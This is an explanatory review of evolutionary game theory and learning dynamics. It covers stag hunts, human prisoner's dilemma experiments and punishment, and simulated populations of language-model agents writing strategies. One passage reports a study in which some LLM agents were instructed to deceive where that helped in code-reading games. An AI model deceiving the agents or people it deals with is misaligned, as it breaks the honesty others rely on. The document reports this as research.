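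In their setting, making one mutation rate a fixed multiple of the other changes almost nothing, because the number of mutations needed matters much more when mutations become extremely rare. When copying is noisy, a fixed multiple can be enough to change which strategy is more common. García and Traulsen showed that for two strategies and any finite strength of selection, unequal mutation rates can reverse any disadvantage in the game. In the 20-agent stag hunt with a selection strength of 0.1, hare's advantage is a factor of 8.2. If hare hunters try stag 20 times as often as stag hunters try hare, the population spends 20/28.2, or 71%, of its time hunting stag. With a selection strength of 1, hare's advantage is a factor of 1.3 billion, which no plausible difference in mutation rates would overcome.

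Exploration can also make a strategy common when it pays no more than the alternative. Suppose A and B always earn the same, but each agent playing B randomly switches to A at three times the rate at which each agent playing A switches to B. On average, 75% of agents then play A. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) gives a similar result for agents who consider their own alternatives instead of copying others. If an agent is insensitive to payoffs, the bias in its mutations alone determines its long-run behaviour. If its mutations are unbiased, it cooperates most of the time exactly when cooperating pays better.

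A majority produced this way looks the same as one produced by rewards. Researchers can tell them apart by running the population without payoffs, and they can use the same control with language-model agents.

Biased exploration can also favour the safe option. García and Traulsen examined a public goods game in which agents could contribute, defect, contribute and punish defectors, or stay out for a fixed payoff. When all mutations were equally likely, the population spent most of its time with everyone contributing and punishing. When agents who stayed out rarely tried joining in, most of the population could end up staying out. Risk aversion naturally produces such reluctance, since joining in means relying on others.

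### Other ways to reach the better convention

Agents' attitudes to risk can also affect how they judge payoffs. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) replaced each strategy's average payoff with

$$\frac{1}{r}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r \times \text{payoff}}\big].$$

A positive $r$ gives extra weight to high payoffs, a negative $r$ gives extra weight to low ones, and an $r$ near 0 gives the ordinary average. Sufficiently risk-seeking populations provably settle on the payoff-dominant convention, while sufficiently risk-averse ones settle on the convention with the better worst case. If the same convention is payoff-dominant and has the better worst case, it prevails whatever the agents' attitude to risk.

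When agents choose the better-rated strategy except for rare mutations, the formula gives a cutoff of $r \approx 0.61$ for the 4/0/3/3 stag hunt. At that value, an agent likes an even chance of 4 or 0 as much as a certain 3, although the gamble averages only 2. So a population would have to be strongly risk-seeking for stag to prevail.

Making agents care about their partner's reward is an easier way to get them to hunt stag. An agent that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag leaves the partner with nothing, which a selfish agent ignores. Suppose an agent gives weight $w$ to its partner's payoff and $1-w$ to its own. Stag is then the better choice once more than $0.75(1-w)$ of partners hunt it, so a weight of one third lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) proves for a general class of learning processes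 that a pair tends toward the better outcome if even one of the two agents is prosocial enough.

Stag hunters can also do well, however rare they are in the population, provided that at least three quarters of their games are with each other. Partner selection could achieve this, and it should be easier here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Defectors seek out cooperators because they earn more from them, but a hare hunter gets 3 from anyone and has no reason to pursue stag hunters.

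Clusters of stag hunters can have a similar effect where agents interact only with neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* summarises population structure in a single number, the structure coefficient $\sigma$. Under weak selection, A is favoured when $\sigma a + b > c + \sigma d$. A large well-mixed population has $\sigma = 1$, and a higher $\sigma$ gives more weight to games between agents of the same type. For the stag hunt, the condition becomes $\sigma > 3$, so a little clustering would not be enough.

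### Reinforcement learners in stag hunts

Most experiments with reinforcement learners use a pair of agents instead of a population, so they show which convention a pair learns but not what share of a population would follow each convention in the long run. Their results vary a great deal, partly because researchers call many different payoff tables a stag hunt, and some make stag much easier to learn than others.

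In a simple calculation, two agents start with random probabilities of hunting stag and adjust them in tiny steps by exact policy gradient. They end up hunting stag if the average of their starting probabilities is above the share of stag hunters at which hunting stag begins to earn more than hunting hare. The table lists the payoffs for stag with a stag hunter, stag with a hare hunter, hare with a stag hunter and hare with a hare hunter, in that order.

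| Payoffs | Share needed for stag to pay better | Random starts that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 2, 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 3, 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4, 0, 3, 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 4, −10, 3, 1 | 92% | 1.4% |

The game in the last row comes from *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021), which proves that policy gradient has a low probability of reaching stag in certain games of this kind. *AllenAct* (2020) reports that the penalty for meeting a stag alone had a similar effect in a small grid world, where two agents could catch the stag together or gather plants separately. They learned to catch the stag when the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2, but when it was 3, they gathered plants and earned less.

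Recent experiments often use games in which the threshold is exactly 50%, so neither convention is risk-dominant. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) used the payoffs in the second row. Three learning algorithms reached stag in all 30 runs, while the others did so inconsistently. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) included simulated humans with a built-in aversion to losses. Most pairings learned to hunt stag, but pairs of ordinary AI learners did not. These successes are less impressive than they would be in the 4/0/3/3 game, where hare is risk-dominant.

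Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used the payoffs in the first row and varied how risk-averse the agents were. Two agents moved around a 9 × 9 grid, collected resources and then met to receive their payoffs. The most risk-averse pairs settled on hare and had a combined return of about 20 per episode, while less risk-averse pairs settled on stag and earned about 60. Mutual stag pays only twice as much as mutual hare, so for the stag pairs to earn three times as much, they must also have completed more games per episode, or the hare pairs must have failed to collect their full payoff.

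Hunting hare had an advantage when partners were unreliable. After training, Gonzales and colleagues made one agent in each pair sometimes depart from its learned behaviour. Pairs that had learned to hunt hare kept most of their reward, while pairs that had learned to hunt stag lost much of theirs. The convention with the lower self-play payoff can therefore be a reasonable choice for an agent that will later meet partners it did not train with.

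Different learning rules can lead to different outcomes in the same game. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two rules in a stag hunt with two stages. Under log-linear learning, agents usually choose the action with the higher reward, and they make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them. With this rule, the pair hunted hare almost all the time as the noise became small. The other rule is designed to find outcomes that are better for everyone, and theory predicts that it leads to stag. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that earlier learners of another type, which repeat rewarded actions and occasionally act at random, can also end up at the risk-dominant outcome.

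## People playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In laboratory experiments, some people also keep to strategies that earn less than other players' strategies. In one treatment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), the most common strategy, always-defect, earned the least of the ten strategies in use. In the paper's other treatments, the most common strategy earned the most or within 1% of the most.

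### An experiment with mistakes

The 384 volunteers played in pairs over a computer network. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. Defecting changed neither player's score. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so a match lasted about eight rounds on average. The computer also reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so any defection they saw might have been an accident.

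Players took part in about eleven matches, each with a new partner. Everyone in a session played the same number of rounds, so nobody could earn more by playing more often.

Players adapted to the mistakes by becoming slower to retaliate. In the treatment where cooperation gave the partner 8 points, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 66% of the time, compared with 42% in a control without mistakes. Two kinds of lenient strategy were common. The first was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner defects twice in a row, along with a harsher version that then defects twice. The second was lenient versions of Grim. Grim cooperates until either player defects and then defects for the rest of the match, while the lenient versions wait for two or three consecutive rounds with a defection before doing so.

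The table shows each strategy's estimated share in the last four matches and its expected payoff in points per match. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated the payoffs by simulating the strategies against each other.

| Partner's gain per point spent | Most common strategy | Best-paid strategy in use | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Always-defect: 29%, earns 3.73 | Always-defect | 29%, earns 3.73 |
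| 2 | Grim after three: 28%, earns 9.02 | Grim after two: 18%, earns 9.03 | 17%, earns 8.53 |
| 2.5 | Grim after three: 24%, earns 14.67 | Harsher tit-for-two-tats: 11%, earns 14.72 | 14%, earns 11.33 |
| 4 | Always-defect: 23%, earns 21.04 | Tit-for-two-tats: 20%, earns 29.67 | 23%, earns 21.04 |

When cooperation was least valuable, always defecting was the only Nash equilibrium. It was also the most common strategy and earned the most. Tit-for-tat was the second most common, with 19%, but earned only 2.40, while grim had 14% and earned 3.02. When cooperation was most valuable, always defecting earned 29% less than tit-for-two-tats. At a ratio of 2.5, always defecting was the third most common strategy but earned the least.

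The players' actual earnings follow much the same pattern. At a ratio of 4, players whose moves best fitted always-defect earned 0.91 points less per round than the others, compared with an expected gap of 0.98. At 2.5 they earned 0.40 less, compared with an expected 0.37. At 2 there was no significant difference, and at 1.5 they earned 0.11 more.

At a ratio of 4, tit-for-tat players earned more than always-cooperate players (29.01 against 28.13). Tit-for-tat had a 7% share of the population and always-cooperate had 6%. Feuds between tit-for-tat players mattered less in this population because these players met always-defect players about three times as often as they met each other.

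Nobody used the best strategy that Fudenberg and colleagues tested at this ratio, which was to defect in the first round and then play tit-for-two-tats. The opening defection takes advantage of other players' leniency, but the strategy's expected payoff was only 0.2% above that of ordinary tit-for-two-tats, so players had little to gain by discovering it.

### Inferring strategies from moves

Average earnings are weak evidence of which strategies people used. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, cite a 2022 experiment in which people played 100 rounds with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With fixed partners, they cooperated 56.1% of the time and earned an average of 212.2 points. With changing partners, they cooperated 28.5% of the time and earned an average of 157. With these payoffs, average earnings per round are $1 + 2p$, where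 $p$ is the fraction of moves that are cooperative, and multiplying by 100 rounds gives exactly these totals. Any mixture of strategies with the same cooperation rate would have earned the same average.

To estimate shares, Fudenberg and colleagues drew up a list of 20 candidate strategies, partly from players' own descriptions of what they had done. They assumed that each player kept to one strategy throughout the last four matches but departed from it at random with some probability $e$. Let $m_{is}$ be the number of player $i$'s intended moves that fit strategy $s$, and $n_{is}$ the number that do not. The estimated shares $p_s$ are those that maximize

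$$\sum_i \ln\Big(\sum_s p_s\,(1-e)^{m_{is}}\,e^{\,n_{is}}\Big).$$

At a ratio of 4, the estimated $e$ was about 9%. Each additional move that fits one strategy but not another therefore makes the first about ten times more likely relative to the second, and three such moves make it about a thousand times more likely. A player made roughly 32 moves in four matches, but many of them do not help tell strategies apart, because different strategies often prescribe the same move. For example, if a player's partners never defected twice in a row, always-cooperate and tit-for-two-tats fit that player's moves equally well. Mistakes help the researchers because they create more situations in which strategies differ.

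The estimates are still rough. At a ratio of 4, always-defect had a share of 23%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and tit-for-two-tats had 20%, with a standard error of 7 points, so it is unclear which was more common. The ranking also depends on how finely the list divides similar strategies. Five lenient strategies had a combined share of 57%, and each earned within about 6% of the best-paid one. So most players in that treatment did fairly well, and always-defect comes first only because the cooperative players are split among nine strategies on the list.

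In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) tested this kind of estimate by asking players for their strategies directly. Players first chose their moves one at a time. They then also wrote a plan, such as what to do after each possible outcome of the previous round, and could revise it between matches. Finally, the computer followed each player's plan in 15 matches for real money, which gave players a reason to write down what they actually wanted to do.

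The most common plans were always-defect, tit-for-tat and grim. In one treatment, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that 36% of players had written tit-for-tat and 41% had written grim, but the estimates from players' moves were 13% for tit-for-tat and 56% for grim. This game had no mistakes, so the two strategies produce the same moves against a partner who always cooperates and against one who always defects. The estimate for always-defect was much closer, at 15% compared with 14% in the plans. This is reassuring for the 2012 result, which depends mainly on identifying defectors correctly.

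### Why the defectors did not change

Fudenberg and colleagues think that always-defect survived because players had not fully learned how others played. A player who always defects because they expect everyone else to defect never finds out how partners respond to sustained cooperation, and the random reversals make the evidence harder to interpret. At a ratio of 4, 16% of players defected in more than 85% of their rounds, so they rarely tried cooperating, much as the Cross learners stuck near a probability of 0 or 1 rarely tried their other option.

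Other players responded to experience, but only moderately. They cooperated in the first round of a match 72% of the time if their previous partner had done so, and 65% of the time if not. The stubborn defectors showed no such response. The researchers also examined whether some players cared about something other than their own earnings, such as doing better than their partner. They had players divide money with a stranger and answer questions about their motives, and concluded that such preferences were not a key factor when cooperation paid well.

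Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, studied games without these random reversals and asked players to predict their partners' moves. The predictions were generally accurate, though too pessimistic early in matches of uncertain length. This need not contradict the explanation from incomplete learning, because beliefs about others' strategies varied substantially from player to player, so a minority could be badly wrong even if the average was about right. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) likewise note that many people always defect even where a cooperative strategy could have earned them more.

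If people make these mistakes because their learning is incomplete, the mistakes should become rarer with practice. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 matches each. In each round, mutual defection earned both players 25 points. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. Depending on the treatment, mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points, and the chance of another round was 1/2 or 3/4.

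In the treatment most favourable to cooperation, with a payoff of 48 and a 3/4 chance of continuing, an estimated 0% of experienced players used always-defect and 56% used tit-for-tat, the latter with a standard error of 19 percentage points. This fits the learning explanation, although these players had an easier task because nobody's moves were reversed.

Cooperation increased with practice only in the treatments where it was both an equilibrium and risk-dominant. In those treatments, cooperation in the first round of a match rose from 47% early in the session to 71% later on. It fell from 31% to 22% in the treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and from 29% to about 6% in the treatment where it could not be an equilibrium.

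One game in the middle group works much like the stag hunt. With a cooperation payoff of 32 and a 3/4 chance of continuing, a match lasts four rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 128 each, and two defectors earn 100 each. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 125, and the tit-for-tat player earns 87. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more than always-defect only if more than 81% of players use it, and its estimated share was 35%. At that share, tit-for-tat earns about 101 per match and always-defect about 109. Always-defect, the majority strategy, was the better choice for each player, even though everyone would have earned more if all had played tit-for-tat.

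### Earnings when the strategies are known

The plans from the 2019 study let us compare shares and earnings without guessing anyone's strategy. The next table does this for a treatment with a cooperation payoff of 32 and a 9/10 chance of continuing. It shows what the five most important plans would earn if they were matched at random in the proportions that players chose. "Suspicious" tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat that defects in the first round.

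| Strategy | Share in the plans | Share estimated from moves | Expected points per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 303 |
| Grim | 22% | 11% | 301 |
| Always-defect | 18% | 23% | 273 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 7% | 7% | 290 |
| Always-cooperate | 2% | 9% | 282 |

Tit-for-tat is the most common strategy and also earns the most. Always-cooperate earns 7% less, because it keeps cooperating with the 18% of players who always defect. In the other four treatments, too, none of these strategies earns more than the most common one, although in three of them another strategy ties or nearly ties with it. So among practised players who made no mistakes, the most common strategy was a sensible choice. A fair number of people still chose something worse, including the always-defect players in the table, who earned about a tenth less than they would have with tit-for-tat.

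### Do punishers earn less?

In these experiments, players could retaliate only by defecting. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues added punishment as a third move. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the treatment. Defecting moved 1 point from the partner to the player. Punishing took 1 point from the player and 4 from the partner. The 104 participants played an average of 79 rounds each, in short matches that had a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round.

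Adding punishment raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of moves when cooperation gave the partner 2 points, and from 43% to 60% when it gave 3. But average payoffs did not change significantly, because punishment reduces both players' payoffs. Each percentage comes from a single session, so differences between the groups of participants could account for some of the change.

Players who punished more earned less. Each additional punishment was associated with a drop of 0.042 points in a player's average payoff per round in the first treatment and 0.029 in the second. In the first treatment, the five highest earners never punished. How often players cooperated or defected had no clear relation to their earnings.

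Those high earners tended to answer defection with defection, much as tit-for-tat does, while low earners answered it with punishment. A tit-for-tat player would therefore count as a non-punisher here, although it counts as a punisher in the partner-choice experiment. Punishment made up only 6–8% of moves, so this is not a case of a majority earning less than a minority.

Much of the correlation may reflect the points players lose by punishing. A player who punishes instead of defecting is immediately 2 points worse off, because defecting gains 1 point and punishing loses 1. Over 79 rounds, that lowers the average payoff by about 0.025 points per round, which is 60% of the drop in the first treatment and nearly 90% in the second. The rest could come from partners retaliating, or from the kind of partners that punishers met.

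That last possibility is a selection effect. Someone who keeps meeting defectors has more occasions to punish and would earn less even if punishing were free. Dreber and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at what players did immediately after a partner defected. Players who were more likely to punish then still earned less, so the researchers concluded that bad luck with partners was not the cause.

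I don't think this settles the matter. If all players followed the same rule, defecting after a partner's first defection in a match and punishing after the second, then players whose partners defected only once would never punish. Players who met persistent defectors would punish after many of the defections they faced, and would also earn less because of their partners. The correlation between punishing and earning less would then appear even though everyone used the same strategy. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by pairing every player with the same set of computer-controlled partners, or by randomly assigning who can punish.

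### Punishment in longer relationships

Punishing may also earn more when partners stay together for longer. Suppose a pair is stuck in mutual defection, which earns both players nothing, and one punishment might persuade the partner to cooperate from then on. With a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round, the pair can expect three more rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point per round in the first treatment, so the punisher gives up 2 points for the chance to gain an expected 3. Punishment therefore has to work more than two thirds of the time to be worthwhile. If 49 rounds remained, it would have to work only about 4% of the time.

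Dreber and colleagues acknowledged that punishment might raise average payoffs in longer experiments. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* notes that the earlier experiments had lasted no more than ten rounds, and describes a later study in which Simon Gächter and colleagues had groups play a public goods game for 50 rounds. Groups that could punish ended up earning more than groups that could not. Once members expected punishment, they contributed more and rarely had to be punished.

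This result is about whole groups, while the correlations in the 2008 experiment compare individuals. Both can be true if punishers earn less than the group members who free-ride on their enforcement.

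## Populations of language-model agents

When people play the prisoner's dilemma, researchers must infer their strategies from their moves. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a complete strategy as a computer program, so researchers know which strategy each agent uses. They can then simulate a population in which the programs spread according to their payoffs. Few such studies report every strategy's share and reward together, but readers can often use the payoff tables and copying rules to work out which strategy earned more.

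### A majority that wins although it earns less

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and tried three prompt styles. In one, the model criticised and then rewrote its first draft. The table shows the average reward per game that ChatGPT-4o's rewritten strategies earned in matches of 1,000 rounds.

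| Opponent | Aggressive strategies earn | Cooperative strategies earn | Neutral strategies earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aggressive strategy | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| A cooperative strategy | 2.57 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| A neutral strategy | 2.63 | 2.99 | 2.97 |

Aggressive strategies earn the least against every kind of opponent. The researchers then simulated populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. An agent draws a random strategy with its attitude for every match. After every agent has played every other agent, one agent copies itself, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a random agent. This repeats until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

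Suppose 8 agents are aggressive, 2 cooperative and 2 neutral. According to the table, the aggressive agents average 2.35 per game and the others about 2.66, or 13% more. Yet the aggressive majority took over the whole population in 49% of runs.

Chance accounts for this. The lead of the non-aggressive agents stays near 13% in every mixture, so the standard formula for this process applies. If they earn $r$ times as much as the aggressive agents and start with 4 of the 12 places, they take over with probability

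$$\frac{1 - r^{-4}}{1 - r^{-12}}.$$

For $r = 1.13$ this is 50%, so the aggressive agents should win the other 50% of the time, close to the observed 49%. If payoffs had no effect, they would win 67% of the time, the same as their starting share. Selection therefore works against them, but with only 12 agents it often fails to overcome their initial majority. In a population of 120 with the same proportions, their chance of winning under the formula would be less than 1%.

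Without the rewriting step, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies formed a convention like hunting hare in the stag hunt. They earned 1.81 against each other, while a cooperative strategy earned 1.55 against them. In a population with 8 aggressive agents, all three types averaged about 1.94, and the aggressive agents took over in 66% of runs, close to their starting share of the population. After taking over, each agent earned 1.81, whereas each agent in a population of cooperators would have earned 3.00.

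Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. When runs started with 8 aggressive agents, the aggressive side took over in 12% to 65% of them, depending on the model and the prompt. With GPT-5.4 Mini's rewritten strategies, aggressive agents earned less than cooperative ones against every type of opponent. Under the published payoffs, an aggressive agent in the starting population averages 1.17 and a cooperative one 1.65, yet the aggressive majority still took over in 28% of runs.

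Mistakes help aggressive agents relative to other agents. When Willis and colleagues reversed one move in ten, the other agents' lead over ChatGPT-4o's rewritten aggressive strategies roughly halved, and the aggressive majority won 63% of runs instead of 49%.

The starting mixture also matters in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), where agents submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing a move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where that helped. They let each pair of types rewrite their programs over ten rounds, repeated this ten times, and used the average payoffs in the replicator equation.

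In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the initial shares. In a game of collecting coins, where a player gains 1 by taking a partner's coin and the partner loses 2, the plain payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture. All types generally earned most when their partner was the cooperative type, but this did not make the cooperative type spread, because its rivals benefited too.

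### A tournament with reproduction

Models can also choose each move during play instead of writing a program in advance. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) started most of their tournaments with 24 agents: two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim, plus two agents running an OpenAI model and two running Google's Gemini. In each of five phases, every agent played every other agent. After each round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament.

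After a phase, the researchers multiplied each strategy's number of agents by

$$\left(\frac{F_i}{\bar F}\right)^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the strategy's average score per move and $\bar F$ is the mean of these scores across the strategies present. They rounded the results to whole agents, then removed agents from the lowest scorer or added them to the highest until the total was 24 again.

The next table shows the two models' final numbers and their scores over the whole tournament. In the tournament with "mutation", the researchers put a randomly playing agent back into the population after each phase.

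| Models and chance of ending | Gemini agents | Gemini score per move | OpenAI agents | OpenAI score per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 2 | 2.543 (8th) | 2 | 2.669 (7th) |
| Basic, 25% | 2 | 2.560 (9th) | 2 | 2.565 (7th) |
| Advanced, 10% | 2 | 2.793 (7th) | 3 | 2.803 (6th) |
| Advanced, 25% | 2 | 2.718 (4th) | 2 | 2.657 (8th) |
| Advanced, 75% | 16 | 2.207 (4th) | 0 | 2.171 (7th) |
| Advanced, 10%, with mutation | 3 | 2.825 (7th) | 2 | 2.745 (8th) |

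In the advanced 25% tournament, the strategies' scores differed, but rounding kept each strategy at exactly two agents throughout. A strategy with two agents normally gains a third agent only if it scores at least 12% above the mean, so a smaller lead does not increase its share.

The 75% tournament has the opposite pattern. Gemini and OpenAI had nearly the same score, but Gemini ended with two thirds of the population and OpenAI died out after two phases. OpenAI's model cooperated in 96% of its moves, and its score comes entirely from those two phases, when it still had cooperative partners. Gemini's score also includes the later phases, when almost everyone defected and earned about 1. A strategy that disappears early can therefore have a misleadingly high average, because it never plays in the later phases, when scores are lower.

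Payne and Alloui-Cros do not publish scores for every strategy in each phase, but we can infer from the reproduction rule which strategies scored more. In phase 2 of the basic 10% tournament, grim was the most numerous strategy, with three agents. In the next phase, grim stayed at three while win-stay, lose-shift doubled from two to four and became the most numerous, so win-stay, lose-shift must have scored highest in phase 2. Grim was still the most common strategy in that phase only because the population shares had not yet adjusted to the difference in reward.

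Phase 4 of the 75% tournament had 17 Gemini agents and 7 agents playing suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens by defecting. After that phase there were 16 and 8. Only these two strategies were left, so suspicious tit-for-tat must have outscored Gemini, by between 3% and 9%. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves over the whole tournament, always at the start of a match, and a partner that defected on one of those moves would have collected 5 points. These rare cooperative moves probably explain the difference in score.

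Gemini was probably also outscored in phase 2 of the mutation tournament. It had the most agents, three, but gained none, while three strategies with two agents apiece each gained one.

This evidence is weak because each condition had only one run, and a difference of one agent can easily be due to chance. The models are also old. The "advanced" models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the basic ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

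### Simulated users who copy better-paid peers

A strategy can also spread because people choose it for their AI assistants. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each pick a model and tell it to act either for the group ("Collective") or for its user ("Selfish"). The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 strategies, in the form of programs, for each attitude in each of three games, 9,216 in all.

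In the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and split equally among the whole group. In the collective risk game, each player again keeps or contributes 1 point, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, which regrows if they show restraint but disappears if they all take as much as they can. Players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they cannot single anyone out for punishment.

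In each generation, users play in random groups of 4 or 64 until everyone has played four games of 20 rounds. Each user then sees one other user's payoff, model and attitude, and decides whether to copy that model and attitude. The decision follows the same noisy rule as in the 20-agent stag hunt, with a selection strength of 1 and payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1. A user therefore copies a peer who earns 0.1 more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a peer who earns the same. Users do not know the details of each other's strategies, so a user who copies receives a newly drawn program of the same type. A few users also change model or attitude at random.

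The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0%, the lowest total reward possible in the game, to 100%, the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

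If payoffs had no effect, each attitude would average 50% of users, because the random changes favour neither. Selection therefore favoured Selfish users everywhere except in small groups sharing a resource. In groups of 64, Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini was the most common choice in two of the games. In the public goods game 65% of users chose it, and in the collective risk game 80% did.

In the public goods game, 0% welfare means 1 point per player per round and 100% means 2 points, so players in the large groups earned about 1.04 points per round. In the collective risk game, 0% is the worst outcome, in which a group falls just short of the threshold and its contributors lose their points for nothing. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes would score 24% on this scale, so the 23% in that game is not a better result.

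### Why Selfish users win in mixed groups

Everyone in a public goods group receives the same amount from the pool, but a free-rider also keeps the point that a contributor gives up, so it finishes each round 1 point ahead of the contributors in its group. A contributor who stops contributing keeps 1 point but loses its share of what that point would have added to the pool, which is 0.5 points in a group of 4 and only 0.03 in a group of 64. It therefore gains 0.5 points by stopping in the small group and 0.97 in the large one. Yet each player gets 2 points per round if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does.

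Users who copy higher earners will therefore spread free-riding, even though it makes the whole population poorer. In the 12-agent case, by contrast, the majority could have gained by copying a higher-earning minority. Willis and colleagues do not report payoffs by attitude, but the Selfish majority in the large groups probably earns slightly more than the remaining Collective users. It earns less only than users would in an all-Collective population, and no such population exists for them to copy.

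The remaining Collective users probably lose little. A program that contributes once, then stops because hardly any others contributed, loses 0.97 points out of a total of about 20. Copying is so noisy that this small disadvantage takes many generations to have much effect, and random changes keep producing new Collective users in the meantime.

Smaller groups help because players can make their contributions depend on what others do. Suppose Collective players contribute in the first round and keep contributing only as long as everyone in the group has, while Selfish players never contribute. In a group of four Collective players, each earns 2 points a round for 20 rounds, or 40 in total. A Selfish player who replaces one of them earns 2.5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, or 21.5 in total. But if the group already contains a Selfish player, a newcomer earns half a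 point more by being Selfish than by being Collective.

In this example, with random groups of four, Collective players earn more on average than Selfish players once they make up 30% of the population. In groups of 64 they need to make up 95%, because a single Selfish player ends cooperation for everyone else in the group. The models' real strategies vary in strictness. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective programs were closest to a rule of contributing only if all three other players had just contributed. Claude's and GPT's were closest to contributing if at least one had.

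Willis and colleagues attribute the survival of Collective users in small groups to group selection, meaning that groups of only Collective users do so well that others copy their members. They used only four games per generation partly to preserve the effect of lucky groupings. But when they raised the number to 16, which averages out much of that luck, the Collective share stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% with the shared resource. Lucky groupings therefore seem to matter less than the average payoff, as in the example with thresholds.

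Making users' copying more sensitive to payoffs lowered the Collective share in most conditions. At four times the sensitivity, the share fell from 40% to 18% in small public goods groups, and welfare fell from 65% to 49%. In small groups sharing a resource, the Collective share fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Most of these users had switched to Selfish Gemini, whose programs managed the resource well in groups of four. The share of "Selfish" users is therefore an unreliable measure of how selfishly their assistants behave.

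### How far a trait spreads without selection

A trait can become common in these simulations without earning more, if the process that creates new strategies tends to produce it. Biased mutation has the same effect in a coordination game. In an early experiment with language models (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), the top half of the agents in each of ten generations survived and gave advice to newly created ones. Cooperation rose among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. These changes may reflect which agents survived, but the experiment could not rule out that they came from how each model tends to rewrite advice.

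In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added a control for this. Their 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question and received 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged agents 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, and paid the same for right and wrong answers.

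Agents that ran out of money left the market. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had a language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model doing the rewriting had information about how the market determined payments.

The neutral condition kept the rewriting but removed the payments. In each round, the researchers deleted two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents, so any change must come from chance or the rewriting. The table shows averages over ten runs. The last column gives the share of the final agents that descended from the most successful of the 20 original prompts.

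| Condition | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Tokens per answer at the end | Share of the largest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 443 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 383 | 32% |

Even in the neutral condition, one family of prompts typically grew from 5% of the population to 32%. Someone who saw only the final population might conclude that this family's prompts were better than the others, although they had given it no advantage.

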